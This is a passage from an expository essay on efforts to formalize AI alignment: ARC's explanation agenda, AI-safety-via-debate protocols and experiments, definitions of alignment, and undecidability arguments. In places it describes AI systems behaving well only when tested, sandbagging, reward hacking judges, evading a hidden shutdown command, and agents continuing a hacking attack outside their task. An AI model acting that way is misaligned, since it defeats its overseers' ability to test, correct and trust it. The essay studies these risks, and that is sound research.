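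The matching sampling principle is the claim that this kind of knowledge is always at least as good as testing. For every network architecture, there should be an estimation method that works for any weights, given an explanation not much longer than the list of weights. The method may take as long as running the network on N random inputs, and its average squared error must be no larger than that from averaging those N outputs. In an early version, the explanation could just contain the answer, so ARC now requires the method to work on questions chosen at random after the explanation is fixed.

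The method must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC hasn't defined. Roughly, it may not assume that a network treats untested inputs like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs, a simple argument suggests an average output of 0, and we get an output of 1 on each of a hundred randomly chosen inputs. Random sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would count the hundred known outputs and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest, giving 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until someone explains why the others should be 1 too. Although this looks perverse for an ordinary network, if a system behaves well only when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is no reason to expect good behaviour elsewhere.

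This principle finally gave ARC a benchmark. Its researchers can compare a method with random sampling by experiment or by proof, and they have many special cases to solve. By the end of 2025 they believed that cumulant propagation could match sampling on wide networks with random weights, and they had made progress on two-layer networks with one trained layer. In 2026 ARC started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its methods for random networks. This time ARC doesn't need to judge entrants' arguments, because a program can score their estimates.

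### Too demanding, or too far from the diamond?

The breaker's rule that any possible case counts against a method could lead people to reject methods that work well in practice, such as those engineers use for satisfiability. No one has shown that training would produce a human simulator. ARC itself expects ordinary training to find an honest reporter in small simulated worlds with a diamond and a robber, because there is little reason for a dishonest one to be easier to learn.

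Christiano and colleagues answered that a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after systems become better than people at important tasks, leaving no time to invent another. They also thought the worst case might be easier to study, since people can test an idea on paper in an afternoon instead of waiting for an experiment. This reasoning is a good argument for using counterexamples to find weaknesses, but a less convincing one for discarding every method that has a counterexample, particularly if no method can survive the worst case.

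ARC has since expanded the information available to its method. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), nobody could analyse a finished network if someone had obfuscated its weights. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. Cryptographers weakened their definition of successful obfuscation when the original proved impossible to meet, but ARC has kept its standard.

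The other objection is that each time ARC made the problem more precise, it moved further from its aim. In 2021 ARC asked what an AI system knows about a diamond, and by 2025 it was estimating the average output of untrained networks. Matolcsi (2025) makes this criticism in the most detail in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*. He worked at ARC for over a year and left because he no longer believed in the plan. He puts its chance of full success at about 0%, and reports that his colleagues usually said 10 to 20%.

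Matolcsi doubts the no-coincidence principle even within mathematics. A Hadamard matrix is an n × n table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected that one exists whenever n is a multiple of 4, but he and his colleagues could find no simple reason why. If we treat the pairs of rows as independent, the expected number of such tables for n = 100 is about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, yet people know how to construct one. ARC therefore had to believe either that the claim about all multiples of 4 is false or that everyone had missed a simple explanation.

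Matolcsi worries most about facts that a network learns from the world. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, which no analysis of its weights could explain. We have to accept this as a brute fact about the data. But if we may also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, we have explained nothing that matters for safety. ARC has avoided this difficulty by studying networks that do purely mathematical tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. He thinks this leaves out the part of the problem where the plan is most likely to fail.

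A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had become clearer. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about the data the system receives, preferably simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model, so it would have to follow from something else. The researcher argued that mathematical tasks are the hard part, and that if ARC fails there, it can no longer attribute the failure to the data. Another ARC researcher had conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the question of brute facts, but thought the question would be easier to answer once there is a definition of "explanation".

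The reply makes failure easier to recognize, but doesn't bring ARC much closer to solving the diamond problem. In June 2026 ARC still didn't fully understand any nontrivial example of finding a network's structure. The test meant to detect when a diamond appears for the wrong reason was "mostly on the back burner", and nobody had managed to state it as a mathematical conjecture. Matolcsi has said he would be extremely impressed by one method that explains several networks trained to do different things, and that this would change his mind about the mathematical tasks.

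## Debate between AI systems as a problem in complexity theory

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) started from a mathematical problem that complexity theorists had already worked out, whereas ARC had to invent its own and kept revising it. The paper's goal was to enable people to supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves, and theorists had studied for decades how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with a great deal.

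### A weak checker and a powerful prover

In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power questions a powerful prover who may be lying. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He shows her the balls, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. If the colours differ, she can always answer correctly, but if they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

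In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that an efficient checker can verify the answer to any question in PSPACE by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP, because a program can try the possible solutions one at a time and reuse the same memory. It also includes questions that seem much harder, such as who wins a turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly.

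One ingredient is a way to check a sum that is too long to add up. Suppose a prover claims to know how many of the 2ⁿ assignments of true and false satisfy a formula. We turn the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for assignments that satisfy it and 0 for the others. The prover sums the polynomial over all variables except the first and sends the resulting polynomial p in that variable. The checker confirms that p(0) + p(1) equals the claimed total. If the total is false, p must be false too. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so if the checker picks a random number r from a large range, the prover's value for p(r) is almost certainly false. The prover then has to justify that value, which is a sum over one fewer variable. After n rounds no variables are left, and the checker calculates the last value directly.

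For that last step he needs the formula, and nobody has a formula for human judgment. We can ask a person whether a clause in a contract is fair, but we can't ask for the value of her judgment when a variable is 17. This makes her judgment an oracle, like those behind the relativization barrier. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that use an oracle, but that a checker can still verify them if two provers compete.

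### Two systems before a judge

In the game Irving and his co-authors proposed, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

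To prove something about the game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H. If H answers the question q alone, the game covers the questions in P. If Alice supplies a solution for H to check, it covers NP. If Bob can reply, Alice needs a statement that convinces H whatever he says. With a polynomial number of turns, the question becomes whether

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

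which means that Alice has a first statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until H accepts. Theorists already knew that we can write every question in PSPACE in this form. So for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play leads to the right answer. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this one still holds when the judge can consult an oracle.

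Counting primes shows how a debate can reduce a long claim to one step. There are 18 primes below 64, but suppose Alice says there are 19. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice divides that range in the same way.

| Range | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob's choice |
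|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 49 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 49 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 49 = 7 × 7. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about all numbers of up to 300 digits would take about 1,000 rounds.

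But Bob has to know which half contains the false count. He can count the primes below 64 himself, whereas no known method is fast enough to count the primes below a 300-digit number. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming optimal play, which can require unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on debates about physics questions in which people played all the parts. They found ways to stop several kinds of cheating. For example, a debater might make an ambiguous claim and decide later what it meant. If the debaters were AI systems, the opponent could counter this by questioning a saved copy of that debater, which wouldn't know how the debate had continued. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

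RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factors other than itself. She splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains one. Bob can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor, but RSA encryption depends on this being infeasible. He therefore has to guess which range to challenge in each round, and after about a thousand rounds the judge will almost certainly be looking at a number that isn't a factor.

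The judge can't side with a debater just because she says an argument must have a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest debater can say this about a correct argument. The trick also works outside number theory. To defend a wrong answer, a debater can choose a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. After many of these choices, she has either reached a true claim or collected enough false ones to support her answer. Barnes and Christiano could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying.

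They had wanted a judge to be able to learn anything an AI system knows. The 2018 theorem had suggested that debate could achieve this whenever a step-by-step argument exists, even an exponentially long one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this was too optimistic, and that with realistic debaters we can essentially trust only what the debaters have enough computing power to verify. They also noted that experts often have good reason to be 90% sure of something without being able to write down an argument a layperson could check.

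### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded by changing the definition. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side must be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge may use only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the task is.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, including her predictions of what people would say wherever a step depends on human judgment. Bob checks the steps and points to one that is wrong, and a person judges that step. Someone training a system to draft contracts would then need to read only a few sentences of each contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version for human judgments that vary at random, and verified that proof in Lean.

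Alice can no longer hide a flaw, because Bob has enough computing power to check everything she has written. But she has to write out an argument in which a person could judge every step, however long the argument becomes. The 2018 game was appealing because a short debate could replace an argument too long for anyone to write out.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to short debates but no longer required Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes an argument, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely its parts are to be true:

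1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice divides the claim into sub-claims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They return to step 2 with this sub-claim.
5. After a fixed number of levels d, a person judges the last sub-claim.

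Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob's probabilities are and whether she has said which way they are wrong. His error is measured against the human judgment at the last level, and against what his next set of probabilities implies at earlier levels. Alice also gets a reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 has no factors. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob answers that exactly one range contains a factor, and that each range is equally likely to contain it. Each of her ten sub-claims is then 90% likely, although her main claim is certainly false. If she says that 90% is too low for a sub-claim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so she gains nothing on average. To do better, she would have to know something about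 where the factor is.

Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice by casting a little doubt on each of many true sub-claims. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be stable. A division into sub-claims is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose Alice claims that more than half of 90 studies found that a drug works, and 60 did. The answers for at least 15 of those 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all ten of its sub-claims, each could be wrong 10% of the time with a different one wrong each time, making the conclusion always wrong, so ρ is 10.

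Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees:

- *Completeness.* If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power Bob has.
- *Soundness.* Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to a/ρ^(d+1) + η, where a is the proportion of questions she answers correctly. He can make η as small as he likes by using more computation.

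So Alice's reward is highest when she answers correctly. Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose but doesn't help a dishonest one. Bob's computation is small compared with searching the whole argument only if each level has few sub-claims. The bound on his computation grows eightfold with each additional sub-claim, and with ten sub-claims it includes a factor of about a billion.

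The first version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one sub-claim is given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, replaced the conditional probabilities with the separate probability of each sub-claim, and became co-authors of the corrected version in July 2026.

### How far stable arguments go

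The same three theorists and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler method. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice states which sub-claims are true, and Bob checks how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

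If Alice falsely claims that most of the 90 studies support the drug and says that 60 do, at least a quarter of her 60 sub-claims must be false, so choosing one at random finds a false one with probability at least 1/4. In general, the chance is at least 1/ρ at each level. With three levels, 99 sub-claims for each claim and a ρ of 4, a single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/64. The full argument has 970,299 final sub-claims, but about 300 debates are enough to expose a false answer with 99% probability.

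This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the 2025 one held on average over many questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that each side does best by following the rules honestly whatever the other does. Li and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgment only as a source of answers. As with obfuscation in cryptography, the impossibility result shows researchers which assumption they would have to change. But Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment the way Shamir's checker reads a formula.

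In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) reach a similar condition without using debate. They doubt that two AI systems will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful. They use a single prover and assume that the conclusion would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers changed, which lets a checker rely on spot checks. Other theorists had already proved that no efficient single-prover method can work in general for unstable computations.

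Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 that we can trust a large argument if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. The newer theorems make this idea precise and show why it is hard to go further. They don't show that the arguments people need will be stable, and Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions lack arguments short or robust enough to check. A mathematical proof is an extreme case, because one wrong step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having AI systems write the proof-like parts of an argument in Lean and debate only the rest.

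### The theorists who joined

The problem attracted people who had never worked on alignment, partly because they could prove theorems about it with tools they already had. Yael Kalai, a cryptographer at MIT, co-wrote *How to Avoid Debate*. The paper takes one requirement from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose research agenda invited work from complexity theorists. The team holds that a result about interactive proofs matters for AI safety only if it still works with an oracle. Aaron Roth, who wrote a textbook on differential privacy with Dwork, taught a course on alignment in 2026.

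AISI's team also funded outside research through the £30 million Alignment Project, to which OpenAI added $7.5 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. In June 2026 Irving, who had been AISI's chief scientist, and others from its alignment team joined researchers from the alignment organization Timaeus to found a nonprofit, Sequent, which they renamed Resolution two weeks later. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that they thought alignment was not on track. Resolution has since received $160 million from the funder Coefficient Giving and plans to automate part of its theoretical research.

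### Experiments with human and AI judges

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates about stories didn't help human judges, but later debates did when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. They designed the experiments so that about half of the judges would start with a false belief about the topic.

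| Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who questioned a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people using a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, without an assigned belief | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without an assigned belief | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. AI judges didn't benefit consistently, which matters because people can't judge every debate in a long training run, so developers would have to use AI judges for most of them.

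Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a system instead of only to question one. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Flash Lite, judged the solutions to provide the rewards. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the same model also played a critic that attacked each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the correct answers produced an accuracy of 77.3%.

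The gain in accuracy is small, but the stability is useful, since developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. However, the critic also learned to fool the judge, which favoured long texts. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words. Both experiments used short exchanges of arguments, so they tested the general idea of debate but not the protocols in the newer theorems.

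### Mistaken judges and imperfect training

The theorems treat a human's answer to a simple enough question as correct by definition, or at most as varying at random. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as the checker, who may make mistakes in carrying out a check. To use its guarantees, we need to know how often a check passes a false claim and how often people carry out the check incorrectly.

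Random mistakes do limited harm, because we can ask several people or repeat the debate. Systematic mistakes are worse, because if people reliably misjudge one kind of question, a dishonest Alice can build her whole argument from such questions, and every final judgment will support her. Stability doesn't prevent this, since it only limits the effect of a few errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the problem of systematic human error to future work.

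The theorems also describe how the best strategies behave but don't establish whether training will find them. The 2025 result is about a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds the best response to it. The proof that Bob has a good response shows how to construct one, but every step uses the correct answers, which nobody could compute in a reasonable time. Shannon's proof similarly showed that good codes exist without giving engineers a practical one.

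The 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues removes part of this difficulty, because Bob can calculate his choices directly. Alice still has to learn to be honest, and honesty is her best strategy only if the final judgments are right. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to write long critiques because those won with its judge.

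## Which of the conditions hold for alignment

The table compares the earlier cases on the six questions that the bridges and the polyhedra suggested. The entries are rough judgments.

| Case | Agreed test | Fit | Earlier practice | Partial results | Repair | People and motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's list | For most problems | Varies | Long | Many | Others restated the vague ones | Prestige |
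| Decision problem | For a "no", only from 1936 | Very close | Methods for special cases | Special cases, reductions | Proof that no method exists | A few logicians |
| Channel capacity | Yes | Close | Decades of telegraphy | Every decibel saved | New channel models | Telephone companies, space agencies |
| P versus NP | Yes | Loose | Many search problems | Thousands of reductions | Weaker assumptions | Many theorists |
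| Secure encryption | Yes, given a hardness assumption | Close after revisions | Centuries of broken ciphers | Reductions | Stronger games | Theorists, companies, governments |
| Differential privacy | Yes | Close if ε is small | Decades of census work | Composition | A weaker goal | Theorists, statistical agencies |
| Fairness of risk scores | One for each definition | Each covers one aim | Scores already in use | Few | None that everyone accepts | Many researchers |
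| Distance rule for images | Yes | Poor | Little study of attackers | Better-scoring networks | None found | Many researchers |
| No-coincidence conjecture | For the conjecture only | By analogy | Little | Few | Several restatements | One small organization |
| Debate | For the theorems | Depends on human judges | Complexity theory, few experiments | Each protocol builds on earlier ones | Stability conditions | A growing group of theorists |

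Almost every case had an agreed test, including the fairness conditions and the distance rule, which disappointed people most.

### What would count as an answer

One simple, exact definition of alignment requires that whenever a person likes option y at least as much as option x, the AI system does too. But a system that is indifferent between all options meets this condition and is useless. We could add a clause to exclude it, as Delta did with the polyhedra. However, people's preferences are often vague or inconsistent, so there may be no ranking to copy.

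Researchers also disagree about what should be aligned with what. Jha and colleagues compare the three meanings they found:

| Meaning | What should be aligned | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in actual use | An outside standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, very capable systems | Goals that don't lead to a takeover |

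Suppose a video site's recommender system maximizes clicks, as its designers want, but makes users more hostile to one another. It is aligned in the first sense but not in the second.

Other definitions classify systems differently from these three. In 2018 Paul Christiano called an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. If a system buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator prefers them to oranges, it has failed at its task but is still aligned in his sense. He called the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system.

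In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines an outcome instead. People will have solved the problem if they have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely use the agents' main abilities, and have not lost control to AI systems that act against the intentions of their designers and users. If they can safely use the agents only for some tasks, such as mathematics, they have "handled" the problem, and if they never build such agents, they have "avoided" it. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out stricter standards, such as permanent safety, so one company could solve the problem in his sense just before another company's system takes over.

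These definitions are too imprecise to prove theorems from, but more exact ones exist. In an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, and the machine has to infer from the person's behaviour what the reward depends on. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, relates such games to the economics of delegation, which covers cases such as shareholders relying on a manager who knows more than they do. He argues that we also have to ask whose interests count, since developers, users and other people affected by a system often want different things. A game with one person leaves out this question. In his view, institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

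Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, replace a single aim with many specific requirements. A self-driving car might have to drive roughly as people do on ordinary roads, and also avoid collisions in dangerous situations. Each requirement consists of a loss function ℓ that measures how badly the system does in a situation x, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for the acceptable average loss. The requirements themselves come from a distribution T, which represents what people want from the system. The goal is to find a system h that minimizes

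Pr over (ℓ, D, τ) from T [ average of ℓ(h, x) over x from D > τ ],

the probability that h violates a randomly chosen requirement. If a single score averaged over all driving, a small improvement on ordinary roads could hide a failure to avoid rare hazards. Here it can't, because meeting one requirement by a wider margin doesn't make up for violating another.

Developers can then train a system on some requirements and test it on new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proved how many new requirements are enough to estimate how much worse the system does on requirements in general than on those it was trained on. They score a system by the average squared amount by which it exceeds its thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, it is enough to test 3,506 new requirements with ten examples each, and the same number of fresh examples from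 the old requirements. The requirements must also represent what people want, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose them.

People also have to decide in advance what they intend an AI system to do. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later caused severe harm, someone judging by results could call the system misaligned, even though it did what people wanted at the time. He warns that unless we fix the intention beforehand, we can describe almost any harm as unintended afterwards.

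Some researchers make the problem more manageable by narrowing it. Stanford's course *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* leaves out misuse by ill-intentioned people and conflicts between people's preferences. The alignment team at UK AISI began with honesty, which it considers relatively easy to define. Honesty would also help with other parts of the problem, because people could ask an honest system whether a plan might cause harm. Narrower aims make it easier to agree on a test, but LaCroix would not accept a solution for one person as a solution to alignment.

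### From a theorem to a trained network

A theorem about alignment usually describes a simplified AI system and simplified people. Its conclusion can depend heavily on how the people are modeled, as in the off-switch game, a small assistance game included in Aaron Roth's 2026 course, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*.

Suppose a machine assigns a 60% chance to its plan being worth +10 to its user and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets her switch it off and she always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the machine has a reason not to disable the switch. But if she judges wrongly with probability e, the expected value of letting her decide is 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. When e is more than 0.4, this is less than 2, so the machine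 does better by acting without asking. The theorem that the machine will defer to her therefore applies to real users only if they are reliable enough and the machine knows it.

For debate, UK AISI lists four claims that a developer would have to defend:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers if they play well.
3. Their behaviour will stay similar when people start using them.
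4. It is safe enough if they are right most of the time.

The first claim can fail if a system deliberately plays below its ability, because training then never discovers and rewards its best play. The theorems about debate support the second claim, given assumptions about human judges and stable arguments. Whether the fourth holds depends on which answers are wrong. If a system answers a billion questions a day and gets one in a million wrong at random, people receive a thousand wrong answers a day, most of them about minor things. A system that can choose its errors could have the same error rate but use all thousand to weaken the security of the computers it runs on.

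Some exact results do apply to real systems. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes a method he devised at OpenAI for marking a language model's text. The model gives each possible next word a probability p, and normally a program picks one at random according to these probabilities. In Aaronson's method, a secret key assigns each word a random-looking number r between 0 and 1, and the program picks the word with the largest r^(1/p). Each word still has probability p of being picked, so the quality of the text doesn't change. But the picked words tend to have high values of r. If the choice is always between two equally likely words, the average r of the picked words is 2/3 instead of 1/2, and someone with the key can easily detect this after a few hundred words.

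The watermarking method works for any language model whose output is random enough. However, a student can remove the watermark by asking for an essay in French and then machine-translating it. People want to recognize AI-written work even after someone has translated or paraphrased it, and researchers are still trying to define that goal precisely.

Aaronson sees a similar gap in research on hidden commands. Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that people can build a secret trigger into some kinds of trained model so that nobody can efficiently find it. Other researchers have since pointed out technical problems in the paper. If the idea works, developers might hide a shutdown command in an AI system that even the system couldn't find by examining its own weights. But the system could get around the command without finding it, by wrapping itself in a program that blocks anything resembling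 a shutdown or by training a successor without the command. "Undetectable" has an exact definition, but the aim is a command that the system can't get rid of, and Aaronson asks how to define that.

He regards alignment as a question about situations unlike those in training. Any AI system that a reputable company releases will have behaved well in tests, and people need to know whether it will continue to do so. Since the 1980s, learning theory has explained why a system that does well on a sample also does well on further cases from the same source. There are few comparable theorems about cases from a different source. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorem holds for any network, however it was trained, but the new requirements and examples must come from the distributions that matter. If a system can recognize tests and behaves differently in them, its test scores may be poor evidence of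 how it behaves in use.

### Failures to study

Early alignment researchers wrote about systems that didn't exist yet, so they had nothing like Lhuilier's crystals to correct their definitions. Researchers now have many examples of AI systems doing things nobody intended. Großmann cites an investigation by the AI evaluation organization METR into the 2026 OpenAI/Hugging Face hacking incident. The AI agents involved noted that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One of them wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

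Other failures are easy to reproduce. One is emergent misalignment, where training a language model on one narrow kind of harmful task makes it deceptive or harmful in other ways. A 2025 review of the field, *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, lists 17 papers on it. In 2025, applicants to Boaz Barak's Harvard course had to replicate a version of this experiment. They could be reimbursed for up to $40 of computing, according to Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*.

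Researchers can also create failures on purpose. UK AISI proposes a test in which one team trains a model to have bad goals and another tries to correct it without knowing what the first team did. The test then measures how much of the bad behaviour remains.

This is an advantage over the people who chose the distance rule for images before studying attackers. But it helps less with takeover avoidance, because a system that could take over might fail in ways that current systems can't. UK AISI also warns that tasks people can easily check may be unusually easy to align. If so, experiments on them would miss the failures that matter most.

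### What adds up

The Alignment Project suggests that formalizing the right intuitive concepts could do for AI security what Shannon's entropy did for information theory. In the meantime, it has published dozens of smaller problems. UK AISI thinks people can work on most of its problems separately without understanding the whole plan, and that there is enough work for ten times as many theorists.

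One of these problems concerns requests with many acceptable answers. Suppose we ask an AI system for a research plan and, from a thousand good ones, it picks one that also serves a harmful goal. Requiring the text to have a particular hash would limit the system's choice of words, but it could keep the same plan and reword it until the hash matched. Researchers would need a way to limit its choice of plans.

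Another problem, from ARC's Eric Neyman, is how much of the training process we need to record to understand a trained network. In the abstract version, x stands for the training data and any random choices, and f(x) for the much shorter trained model. The question is whether there is always a summary of x, not much longer than the model, that lets us efficiently compute everything about the model that we could efficiently compute from x.

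Aaronson suggested a possible counterexample. Let N be the product of two large primes p and q, and let f(x) be the remainder when we divide bˣ by N, for a suitable fixed b. Someone who knows x can also compute the remainder of cˣ for any other suitable base c. The remainder of x after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short summary that would be enough for this. But nobody knows how to compute that summary, or any other that works, without factoring N. Complexity theorists can work on this question without knowing anything about neural networks.

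These problems are exact, but unlike NP-complete problems, they have no reductions connecting them to one another or to alignment as a whole. An answer to Neyman's question would help ARC's plan but might not help debate.

Guarantees about single systems may not combine either. Differential privacy and some security definitions have rules for combining them, but Großmann argues that alignment generally lacks one. He cites research in which organizations of AI agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned. A result about how the alignment of separate systems combines would therefore be particularly useful.

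### Is alignment undecidable?

Several papers use Turing's work to argue that nobody can verify alignment. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it will ever do something harmful. For any machine M, we can write a program that first runs M harmlessly and, if M halts, does something harmful. This program is harmful exactly when M halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem from 1953 generalizes the argument to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or no program has.

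Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, takes this furthest. Others had proposed using only finite systems that are certain to halt, since a program can in principle check every case. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this works for one fixed system, though the check may take impossibly long, but argues that a general AI system will modify itself, and that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. He adds that having a second AI system supervise the first doesn't solve this, because the second would be just as hard to verify. He concludes that we can guarantee lasting safety only for systems that no longer change what they compute.

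But these theorems are about procedures that must give the right answer for every program, and engineers don't have to accept every program. They can use a checker that approves a system only if it comes with a proof of safety that the checker can verify. The checker will reject some safe systems, but it never has to solve the halting problem. Programmers do something similar when they write loops that count down to zero, which they can easily prove will stop. An AI system could also be allowed to modify itself only if it supplies a proof that the new version keeps the required property.

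Gumbau Mezquita calls methods of this kind sacrifices, because each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. That is true, so the question is how much we would have to give up. The certified image classifier in RobustBench's ranking, for example, gave up more than half of its accuracy.

Fortnow describes the practical difficulty in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025). Rice's theorem always applied to ordinary programs, but people who wrote a well-designed program knew how it was supposed to work. Nobody designs the calculations inside a neural network, so we can mostly only look at its inputs and outputs. Today's networks are hard to verify mainly because people didn't build them to be checkable. Rice's theorem is about all programs, and it doesn't show that programs built to be checkable would be useless.

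Großmann uses more specific results, including proofs that verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-hard. He also cites a result that language models can be constructed for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. He grants that these are worst-case results and that restricted systems may be easier to check; satisfiability is likewise NP-hard in the worst case but easier in some restricted forms.

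An impossibility proof is most useful when it shows people what to change, as Dwork's proof about privacy did. The undecidability results similarly suggest giving up on a checker that recognizes every safe system, but they don't help much with the harder choice of which property to check. That difficulty also affected the 2015 formal statement of the shutdown problem, which listed conditions but gave no solution that met them all.

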